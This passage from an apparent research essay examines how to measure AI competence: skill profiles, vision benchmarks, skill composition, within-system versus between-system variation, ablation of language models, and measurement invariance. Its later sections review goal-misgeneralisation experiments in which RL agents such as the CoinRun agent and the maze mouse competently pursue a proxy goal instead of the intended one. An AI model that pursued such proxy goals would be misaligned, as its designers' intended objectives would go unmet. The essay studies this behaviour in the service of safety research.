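Profiles can also explain scores that look contradictory. In the version that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* under the same title, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. Its ability levels in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical question from the first benchmark, GSM8K, requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in those skills, while one from the last, OlymMATH Hard, requires levels around 4 and sometimes 5.

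GPQA requires easier reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but also requires scientific knowledge, and the model scored slightly lower on it, at 59.1%. The profile also suggests that a fall in quantitative reasoning from 4.5 to 3 would barely affect the model's GSM8K results, but a fall to 1 would lower them substantially.

### Predictions for unfamiliar tasks

A profile is useful in a changed environment only if it predicts results there. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's demand levels whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared it with two programs that used the question's wording, one of them a fine-tuned language model. They then repeated the comparison on held-out tasks and on whole held-out benchmarks. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

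| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average of word meanings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand levels were no better than those of a language model reading the question, but their accuracy fell less on new material. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the average difference was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the language model.

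The AUC fell less for GPT-4o, from 0.88 to 0.83, than for the reasoning model o1, from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou and colleagues, is calling for an updated set of questions.

These results support the demand scales more directly than they support the profiles. The program learned from each model's past results which demands made questions hard for that model, but it did not take the 18 ability levels as inputs. Some of its accuracy also came from features that are not skills in the ordinary sense. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues report fairly good predictions from just three such features: how unusual a question is, how long it takes, and how hard it is to guess.

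Later work uses the scales with fewer test questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small sets of questions, and Zhou and colleagues obtained nearly the same profiles from 6,179 questions as from the full set. But the scales cover only text and have no adequate measure of navigation, so nobody can yet use them to assess an agent in a maze.

### Errors in visual perception

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) shows how uneven the best models' profiles still are. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each question starts from a prompt aimed at a single skill, so a wrong answer indicates which skill failed.

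The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

That percentage depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues also designed the exam to target weak spots, keeping only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. There is better evidence that vision is a separate skill: when the models spent more effort on reasoning, they improved much less on visual questions than on text and symbols. If both relied on one ability, extra reasoning should have helped more evenly.

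Other tests find similar weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, reports consistent failures among current models. *Do You See Me* (2025) shows how a visual error can lead to a wrong answer even when the arithmetic is correct. A model had to count black dots in certain boxes of a picture. It misread the picture, listing 2, 2, 1, 0 and 2 dots, and added these correctly to get 7, but the right answer was 4.

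### Who chooses the skills

The objection that someone has to choose the skills applies to these studies too. Burden and colleagues decided in advance that navigation and vision were two abilities, and a different list would have given a different profile. Zhou and colleagues concede that all such lists are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

Researchers can at least revise a list of skills when the evidence goes against it. Kelly and colleagues began with five broad areas, including logical reasoning and visual perception. In a pilot set of 500 questions, they found that a single question often mixed several skills, so they divided the areas into 23 narrower ones.

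Prediction is a stricter test of a list of skills. Zhou and colleagues tried other lists, including Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use, and report that none predicted nearly as well as theirs. This is evidence that the choice of list matters.

But prediction does not identify one correct list, because several lists could predict the same system's performance well. When Zhou and colleagues kept only six of their features, five skills and how hard a question is to guess, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 on average. The ADeLe Team goes further, saying the initial choice matters little as long as researchers test it by prediction and select the dimensions that turn out to be relevant.

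The objection therefore has some force against treating a profile as a catalogue of a system's parts, but less against using one to report whether a system has a particular skill. Whether a mouse can tell cheese from floor has a definite answer, and a tester can find it without knowing how many skills a mouse has altogether. But the tester can't conclude that no other skill is missing, as Team B's experience with the fraudsters shows.

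### Whether combining skills is a further skill

Multiplying skill levels assumes that a system with all the necessary skills can use them together. A model might write metaphors and argue by analogy, yet fail when asked to do both in one paragraph. If so, combining skills may itself be a skill, and tests of each skill alone would not measure it.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed an early theory of how language models come to combine skills in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They pictured pieces of text as one set of points and basic skills as another, with a line from each text to every skill needed to understand it. They defined a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about the texts connected to that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills as its success rate on questions about the texts connected to all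 of them.

As models and their training data grow, the models' overall error falls at a fairly predictable rate. If texts mix skills at random, the remaining errors can't concentrate on most combinations of skills, so competence at combinations rises with competence at single skills.

Under the product rule, a model with a 90% success rate on each of five skills would succeed on all five together 59% of the time. With a 98% success rate on each, it would succeed 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate on each skill from 10% to 2% would therefore make the model about as reliable on all five together as it used to be on one.

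The theory depends heavily on random mixing. A mouse trained only with cheese in the upper right corner has not had that kind of training, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to find cheese elsewhere.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea by picking k skills at random from a list and asking a model for a short text that uses all of them. A list of 100 skills has 4,950 possible pairs but about 75 million groups of five, so a model cannot have seen most groups of five in training. GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, did reasonably well with five skills, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that it was combining skills in new ways.

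Later work suggests that models can learn to combine skills, and that practice with some skills helps them combine others. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers trained smaller models on texts that each used up to three skills. The models became better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills the researchers had left out of the training texts.

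*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats the combination of skills differently. Under this theory, advanced skills develop from simpler ones, and a model can do a task only if its network of skills contains a path between every pair of skills the task needs. A model could therefore have all the necessary skills and still fail because some of them aren't connected.

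A profile can accommodate this with one more term:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × c

where c is the chance that the system brings the two skills together. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on each skill alone but only 60% of the time on both, c is 0.6/0.81, or 0.74. If c differs from one pair of skills to the next, a complete profile needs an entry for every pair, and it soon becomes too long to measure. If c is much the same for all pairs, it needs only one more entry. The transfer to untrained skills in the 2024 experiment favours this second possibility.

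That would partly support the view that competence is one quantity. Nearly every demanding task needs several skills at once, so a shared ability to combine them would raise or lower most scores together, much as a general factor does. But this ability could not replace the skills themselves, because even with c at its maximum of 1, the product is zero for a mouse that cannot recognise cheese.

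## Differences between systems and changes within one system

Factor studies compare many systems at one time, but a claim that an agent has kept its competence compares one system before and after a shift. The result of either comparison can't be inferred from the other. Even if two skills correlate perfectly across systems, one can change without the other within every system.

Suppose five agents must navigate to a coin and recognise it. Each agent's navigation level equals its recognition level, and its chance of success is the product of the two. A shift, such as a change in the coin's appearance, then cuts every agent's recognition to a tenth of its original level and leaves navigation unchanged.

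| Agent | Navigation (unchanged) | Recognition before | Recognition after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.064 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Navigation and recognition correlate at 1 across the agents before the shift, and they still do afterwards, because dividing every recognition level by ten doesn't change the correlation. Factor analysis starts from standardised scores, so both times it finds the same single factor, which accounts for all the variance. Yet agent E, which never failed before the shift, now fails nine times out of ten, even though it navigates as well as before.

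Skills can also be uncorrelated across systems but change together within each one. Suppose four agents have navigation and recognition levels of 0.4 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and 0.8 and 0.8. The two skills are uncorrelated across these agents. If fog halves both levels in every agent, the skills fall together within each one, as they would if a single quantity determined both.

A skill profile avoids part of this problem, since Burden and colleagues could infer one from a single agent's results. But each of their profiles describes an agent under one set of conditions, so a claim about whether an agent keeps its competence when conditions change would need two profiles.

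### Einstein's intelligence and Einstein's height

Psychologists have argued for decades about the same gap between differences across people and changes within one person. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) consider the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent. They accept that differences in a latent variable may cause differences in scores between people. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as a general factor, that a statistical model uses to explain scores. But the usual model gives each person one fixed position on the variable, so the variable cannot explain variation within Einstein. The model supports only the claim that a less intelligent person in his place would have scored lower.

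They also describe the steps Einstein might take to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and general intelligence is not one of them. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13.

Height, by contrast, describes both differences between people and changes within one person, since platform shoes let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Borsboom and colleagues call such a variable locally homogeneous and expect few psychological variables to qualify. They cite simulations by Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had a different structure, such as one factor for one person and two for another. In a comparison of these people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even if most of the individuals had some other structure. A strong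 general factor across language models could likewise hide differences in how skills relate to one another within each model.

Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each subject. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. If Weinberger is right, treating the general factor as a cause of test scores also implies a claim about what happens inside each system, which correlations across systems do not test.

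In 2004 Peter Molenaar stated the conditions under which results about a population carry over to individuals. The main condition is ergodicity. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that an ergodic process must be stationary, so that its averages, variances and correlations do not change over time, and homogeneous, so that these are the same for every individual. A shift that lowers an agent's performance violates stationarity, and a leaderboard of models that differ in size and training violates homogeneity.

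When the conditions fail, a relationship can even reverse direction. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate, but a typist who has to speed up makes more errors. They still consider comparisons between people useful, since much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from such comparisons. They advise stating a theory precisely enough to predict patterns both between people and within one person, and then checking both. A single-ability theory of AI competence would have to predict how skills decline together within one system as well as how they correlate across many.

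Researchers can check this more easily in AI systems than in people. To test a person many times without the person remembering earlier attempts, they would need what psychologists have called brainwashing after each one. They can restart a network from the same weights for every attempt. They can also damage a copy of the network and see which skills remain.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used brain injuries to find out which abilities people can lose separately. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the standard argument to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who described it in 1955. Suppose an injured patient can tell objects apart normally by touch but poorly by sight. This single dissociation may show only that the visual task is more vulnerable to damage of any kind. In Karl Lashley's experiments, rats kept their habit of running a simple maze after losing up to half of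 their cortex, but losing more than 15% seriously disturbed their running of a complex one. This difference does not show that the two mazes need separate abilities.

A double dissociation adds a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, who performs normally by sight and poorly by touch. Greater vulnerability of the visual task cannot explain both patients. Different losses of one shared resource cannot explain them either, if having more of the resource never makes performance worse, because the patient with more of it left would do at least as well as the other on both tasks.

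Researchers often settle for a weaker pattern, in which each patient is merely better at one task than at the other. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) shows how one resource can produce this pattern. Suppose two patients have lost 25% and 70% of the same resource. On a task where performance falls in proportion to the loss, they score 75% and 30%. On another task, small losses barely lower the score but large ones lower it sharply, so they score 98% and 10%. The first patient does better on the second task and the second patient does better on the first, even though they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost.

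Bates and colleagues also point out that judging how unusual a split between a patient's scores on two measures is requires knowing how strongly the measures normally correlate. If they correlate at 0.9, a patient 0.8 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 below on the other is much rarer than a patient two standard deviations below on both. If the measures were uncorrelated, the second patient would be rarer. Correlations across systems therefore help in judging a single case, even though they do not determine what happens in it.

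Another objection came from work on artificial networks. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that had learned to read words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones and relied more on the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it. Damage to those connections hurt concrete words more, while damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more. The network had no separate module for either kind of word. The dissociation was still real, because the two kinds of word depended unequally on two sets of connections, and that may be enough to settle whether one can fail without the other.

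*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Juola and Plunkett, raises the more damaging possibility that an apparent double dissociation is just the extreme end of ordinary variation in performance. They found dissociations of this kind in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. A researcher who looks through many damaged networks for striking cases will find some.

Davies replies that a double dissociation was meant as evidence for separate components, not as proof of them. It supports separate components if they explain the pattern better than the alternatives do. This inference assumes that the mind has fairly independent components, that injury removes components without adding new ones, and that healthy people share the same basic arrangement.

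### Damage to language models

Researchers now apply this logic to language models through ablation, switching off chosen parts of a network or replacing their activity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. For each task, they took the most important 0.1% of neurons, replaced each one's activity with its activity on the other problem in the pair, and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

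| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Damaging the neurons for one domain lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% in that domain and 2.5% in other domains. Models with damaged language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason, while models with damaged physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Damaging language neurons hurt language far more than damaging formal-reasoning neurons did, and the reverse was true for formal reasoning, a pattern that a single resource cannot produce.

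Han and colleagues chose the four domains in advance from research on the human brain, but grouping the tasks by shared neurons alone gave nearly the same four. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-2, an early model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else. Davies's assumptions are also safer here than in patients, since a network with fixed weights does not reorganise after damage, and the pattern was similar in all six models. These results are compatible with a strong general factor across models, because a model that is better than other models in all four domains can still lose its ability in only one of them.

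Earlier evidence was more mixed. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making verbs agree with subjects, with five that need reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. For each task, they searched five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carry values from altered inputs. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct connections in the two. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and one of the others, so there was no distinct shared network for linguistic form. Yet form circuits performed better on other form tasks than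 on the remaining tasks. The models were smaller than Han and colleagues' and the method traced connections, not neurons, so the two results do not directly conflict.

Architecture may also matter. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that damage was more separable in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts, and more diffuse in ordinary dense models.

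Hanna and colleagues warn that ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can push a network into a state it never normally enters, so performance may collapse even if the neuron had little to do with the task. Comparing how much ablation harms two abilities is also hard. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one component of a model at a time to see whether this harmed reading and writing differently. The paper withdraws its index of the difference because the index depended on the arbitrary scales of the two scores. It also withdraws a second statistic because it was explained by a term that both scores shared.

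Even a clean ablation shows only that two skills can fail separately. It doesn't show whether a particular shift in the environment would separate them, because such a shift changes the network's inputs and leaves its neurons intact.

### Whether the test still measures the same ability

Comparing one system before and after a shift also requires a test that measures the same thing both times, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. A test is invariant if two systems of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, even if they take it under different conditions. In item response theory, this means each question must keep the same difficulty b and discrimination a.

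Suppose a system of ability θ = 1 attempts a question with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0. Its chance of success is 82%. If translating the question into another language raises the difficulty to 1, the chance drops to 50%. It would also drop to 50% if the system lost one unit of ability and the difficulty stayed the same, because the formula depends only on a(θ − b). If every question became harder by the same amount, no analysis of the answers could distinguish a harder test from a weaker system.

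To study how questions change in translation, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about a hundred language models a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages and a broader set of academic questions in seven. They estimated the properties of the questions separately for each language, then compared the results using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the questions have the same order in every language and near 0 if the orders agree only by chance. For the mathematics problems, W was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that separates them well in English may therefore do so poorly in Swahili.

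To find the questions responsible, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors to align each language's scale with English. They then tested whether each remaining question had become harder or easier relative to the anchors. The instability came from particular questions, not from a uniform effect of each language. The method assumes that the anchors' difficulty did not change across languages, since a rise in difficulty shared by all of them would look like a loss of ability.

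The mouse's score for reaching cheese has a more serious version of this problem, because the score depends on recognising cheese only when the cheese is no longer in the corner. A fall in the score therefore does not measure how much of any one ability the mouse has lost.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

The best evidence that comparisons between systems do reveal what survives a shift comes from image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and shifted data. Classical theory limits the difference between a model's two accuracies only to some measure of the distance between the two kinds of data, so when that distance is large, almost any pattern is possible. Instead, the models lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a new collection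 made in much the same way, familiar accuracy explained 99.7% of the variance in shifted accuracy. For satellite photographs from later years, the figure was 98.4%. (Both figures use a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.)

The line held for very different methods, from nearest neighbours to modern neural networks. It also held when Miller and colleagues tested the same network at successive points in its training. The pattern is therefore hard to explain as only a ranking of unrelated systems, and it supports the view that one number contains much of the information about performance after a shift.

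But the line compares systems, or successive versions of one system, that all face the same shift. A model with higher familiar accuracy will usually have higher shifted accuracy, though both models can lose accuracy in the shift. In the coin example, each agent's success after the shift is exactly a tenth of its success before, so the five agents lie exactly on a straight line even though the best of them falls from 1.0 to 0.1. In the real data, too, accuracy often dropped substantially. Researchers who have measured the line on other models can use it to forecast the shifted accuracy of a new model that resembles them. However, the forecast is for the score on the whole task and does not identify which skill failed.

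The line also fits some shifts poorly. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations when they added random noise to images. Among models trained to detect tumours in tissue samples, those with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new one. More recently, *AgentPerturb* found only a weak association between language-model agents' general capability and their loss of score.

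## Agents that keep moving competently and fail the task

A score for a whole task does not identify the skill that failed, but the path an agent takes through a maze or video game gives more information. Navigation involves at least three skills: avoiding collisions (getting past walls, pits and enemies), finding a route (choosing the turns that lead to a given place) and locating the target (working out where that place is, which requires recognising the target if it moves from level to level). A walk to a fixed corner tests the first two skills but not the third, yet when a mouse walks briskly to an empty corner, observers usually say that its ability to navigate is intact.

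### A coin that moves

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of competent misgeneralisation. The one they analysed most closely uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is its only source of reward. In training, the coin always lay at the right end, against a wall. After the agent had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

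Such a run shows that the agent can move without colliding with anything. It hardly tests route-finding, because heading right is nearly always correct and the agent can reach the end wall without finding the coin.

Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stalls, which they classed as capability failures, on training levels, where the coin is typically at the end. They counted runs that reached the end without the coin on levels where they had moved the coin. An agent that died jumping towards a moved coin would therefore appear in neither count. This gap is probably small for an agent that ignores the coin, because moving the coin leaves the enemies and obstacles as they were, and an agent that reaches the end has evidently got past them. The death rate on training levels is a weaker guide to how often an agent dies on the changed levels if it turns aside to get the coin.

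An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident now and then. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by treating the coin as invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a moved coin less often than an agent that ignored it would, so they seem to have responded to it a little. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agents earned nearly the same average reward over ten training runs whether the coin was visible or not. This suggests that their successes were accidents. Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, so the two sets of agents may differ in whether they can locate a moved coin.

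Agents can easily be taught to collect the coin wherever it is. When Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in just 2% of training levels, agents missed the coin far less often when it was moved, and more randomisation helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. The original agent may nonetheless have lacked the skill, since 2% of 100,000 levels gives an agent 2,000 levels to learn it from.

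The algorithm trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The agent may still be able to detect the coin, because the coin and the end wall always appeared together on training levels, so using the coin would not have improved the critic's estimates.

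The actor does not follow the critic's estimates closely. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the estimates peaked just before it, so an actor that followed them would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Its behaviour therefore fits "move right" better than "go to the wall", and the critic's estimates are poor evidence about which objects the actor responds to.

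Some shifts do stop an agent from moving competently in CoinRun. In a talk on this work, Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the image the agent sees and presented the result as a capability failure. Unlike moving the coin, which affects one object, changing the contrast also alters how every obstacle looks.

### Mazes, lines and keys

In the maze experiments, the agent, a mouse, also has to find a route. The mouse trained with cheese in the upper right corner found its way to that corner through mazes it had never seen. It has no memory and chooses each move from a single picture of the maze, so it cannot have been replaying a stored sequence of turns. But the corner was its only destination, so these runs do not show whether it could find a route to anywhere else.

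Langosco and colleagues also trained mouse agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

In a second maze experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place instead of a fixed one, so the agent had to find it by sight. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in each maze. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the mazes where the way to it did not lead through the line (n = 102, margin of error about six percentage points). It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

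All three parts of navigation still worked here, since the agent spotted a yellow object in an arbitrary place and walked to it. The experiment did not test whether the agent could tell a line from another shape. Everything yellow in training was a line, so the agent could find the line by colour alone. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, it may have lacked the one skill that their goal required and the goal it pursued did not.

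Keys and Chests gives better evidence about the skills that the intended goal requires. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It still found and opened chests, so it had kept those skills and was using them.

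In one exception, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right of the picture. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent had probably seldom seen many in the display. Whatever the cause, mistaking the displayed keys for keys in the maze is a recognition problem. The same agent can therefore show a misdirected goal and a small capability failure, sometimes in the same episode. Langosco and colleagues report much lower reward on the test mazes than on the training mazes, but that figure does not separate the two problems.

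### A misleading partner and an upside-down view

In Shah and colleagues' coloured-spheres environment, the agent navigated well while following a misleading partner but got stuck when the researchers flipped its view. The network was the same in both cases, so whether the agent's navigation "generalises" depends on what changed.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds 32 metres square, with randomly generated obstacles and five places to visit. They ran 100 random seeds with each kind of partner: one that knew the correct order, one that always went to a wrong place next, and one that moved at random. They measured the agent's score, which is indirect evidence of navigation because an agent could hardly collect so many penalties following the misleading partner without navigating well.

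However, following a partner is easier than navigating alone, because the partner provides the route and the destination. The agent only has to keep track of the partner and avoid the obstacles. The partner stayed throughout the test, whereas in training it sometimes vanished partway through an episode and the agent had to remember the order of the spheres. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it can recall a demonstration long after the expert has left. The agent can therefore probably get from sphere to sphere on its own, but the test with the misleading partner did not check this.

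That test also did not check whether the agent could have found the right order by exploring. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it had the information to detect its mistakes, but using that information would have taken another skill, which it had seldom needed while it had a reliable partner. The agent was also trained on a separate objective, predicting its partner's relative position, which may have strengthened the skill it retained.

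There is less evidence about the flipped view. Shah and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour and show an example of its path, but give no scores comparable to those for the different partners. The result also does not establish which part of the agent's navigation failed. A flipped picture could disrupt collision avoidance, route-finding and recognition of the partner all at once, but an agent that had lost only the ability to find its partner might also get stuck in one place.

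### Running an agent for longer

In another experiment, Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues measured an agent's skill at both the intended goal and the unintended one. On a 14-by-14 grid, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to concentrate on shields until the monsters are gone, then on apples.

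Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. The agent had often destroyed every monster by the later steps, which made shields useless. It still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The researchers kept eight of ten training runs, ran each for 100 episodes and counted the shields and apples collected.

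The agent kept eating some apples, so it could still find and reach them. The counts don't show whether it did this as well as the agent with longer training, so weaker skill could explain part of the shortfall in apples. But a sudden loss of skill is unlikely, because the only unfamiliar thing about the later steps was the absence of monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

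### Agents that reach neither object

Most of these experiments use one kind of change and a few agents. Brown and Young trained each of 298 agents on one or two target objects in small mazes, then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that did not appear in training. They ran 100 episodes per test and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

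For each agent, Brown and Young fitted Elo ratings, the system used in chess, to the objects using three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. An agent could hardly produce such a consistent order without telling the objects apart and walking to them, so all three parts of navigation must have still worked in many episodes. Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did, so the 89% preference for colour over shape in the yellow-gem experiment is not a general rule about maze agents.

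The episodes in which an agent reached neither object are harder to interpret. Brown and Young treat "neither" as a third competitor and set its rating to zero. Under their formula, the odds of the agent reaching an object with rating V, as against reaching nothing, are 10^(V/400). If both objects in a maze have a rating of zero, the three outcomes are equally likely, and the agent reaches neither object in a third of episodes. If both have a rating of −100, the share is

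1 / (1 + 2 × 10^(−100/400)) = 0.47

The objects' ratings were negative on average, so for a typical pair the formula implies that agents reached neither object in more than a third of episodes. The effect was weaker in agents trained on a wider range of colours and shapes.

An episode of this kind could be a capability failure, or the agent could be moving well without heading for either object. The mazes have only 64 squares, including walls, and an agent moving at random would probably reach one of two objects within 200 steps in more than half of episodes. Some of the agents may therefore have stalled or circled. The recorded outcomes cannot confirm this because they include which object an agent reached but not how it moved.

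### Reward for reaching the wrong place

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured skill on the shifted levels. They built three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner in training. In the second, it is usually on a dish in training, but the test levels separate the cheese from the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. After training, they calculated each agent's return for the true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and for the proxy goal, such as reaching the dish, on levels that separate the two goals.

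Agents trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mixture of levels often earned a low true return and a high proxy return. The high proxy return is direct evidence that they could still navigate, because an agent that bumped into walls or took wrong turns would not earn it. The dish is not always in the same corner, so agents that reach it can also locate a target whose position varies. But the proxy return does not show whether they could locate the cheese. Recognizing it should at least be easier here than in the original maze, because the agent receives a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture.

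In the corner and key gridworlds, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish gridworld, about 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour levels on which the agent falls far short of the best possible return. These methods usually succeeded with fewer levels that distinguished the two goals.

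Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one layout of walls and mapped the return for each. Agents could succeed at some positions and fail at others, and those that had trained with more of the separating levels reached the cheese in a larger share of positions. The maps come from one of eight training runs, and they do not show whether an agent that missed the cheese could not locate it or passed it by.

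Agents mostly moved without serious trouble in all these experiments except those with the flipped view and the altered contrast. The evidence is more mixed on whether they could find routes and locate the intended target.

| Experiment | Finding a route | Locating the intended target |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | Hardly needed | Slight response to the coin in one study, none in another |
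| Maze, cheese moved from the corner | Seen, but only to the corner | Not tested |
| Maze, yellow gem and red line | Seen | Yellow object located; recognition of lines not tested |
| Keys and Chests | Seen | Seen, since the agent opened chests |
| Spheres, misleading partner | Partner supplied the route | Not tested without the partner's help |
| Monster Gridworld | Open grid, so little needed | Seen, since the agent ate apples |
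| Cheese on a dish | Seen | Dish located; cheese not tested separately |

The cases that resemble the mouse in the corner therefore provide the least evidence that the agent could have achieved the intended goal.

### Changing the destination inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the missing evidence for one of the mice trained by Langosco and colleagues. During its training, the cheese lay anywhere within the 5 × 5 squares at the upper right of the maze. In 5,239 runs where the cheese lay outside that region and the path to it branched off from the path to the corner, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It can evidently locate cheese in many places where it never found any in training. Mice trained with the cheese in the corner square, or within the 2 × 2 squares at that corner,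 did not go after cheese outside the 5 × 5 region.

The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close. Mini and colleagues could predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances in the maze. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even when the number of steps was the same, whereas only the number of steps would matter for an ideal route-finder. Either the mouse locates distant cheese less reliably, or distant cheese has less influence on where it goes.

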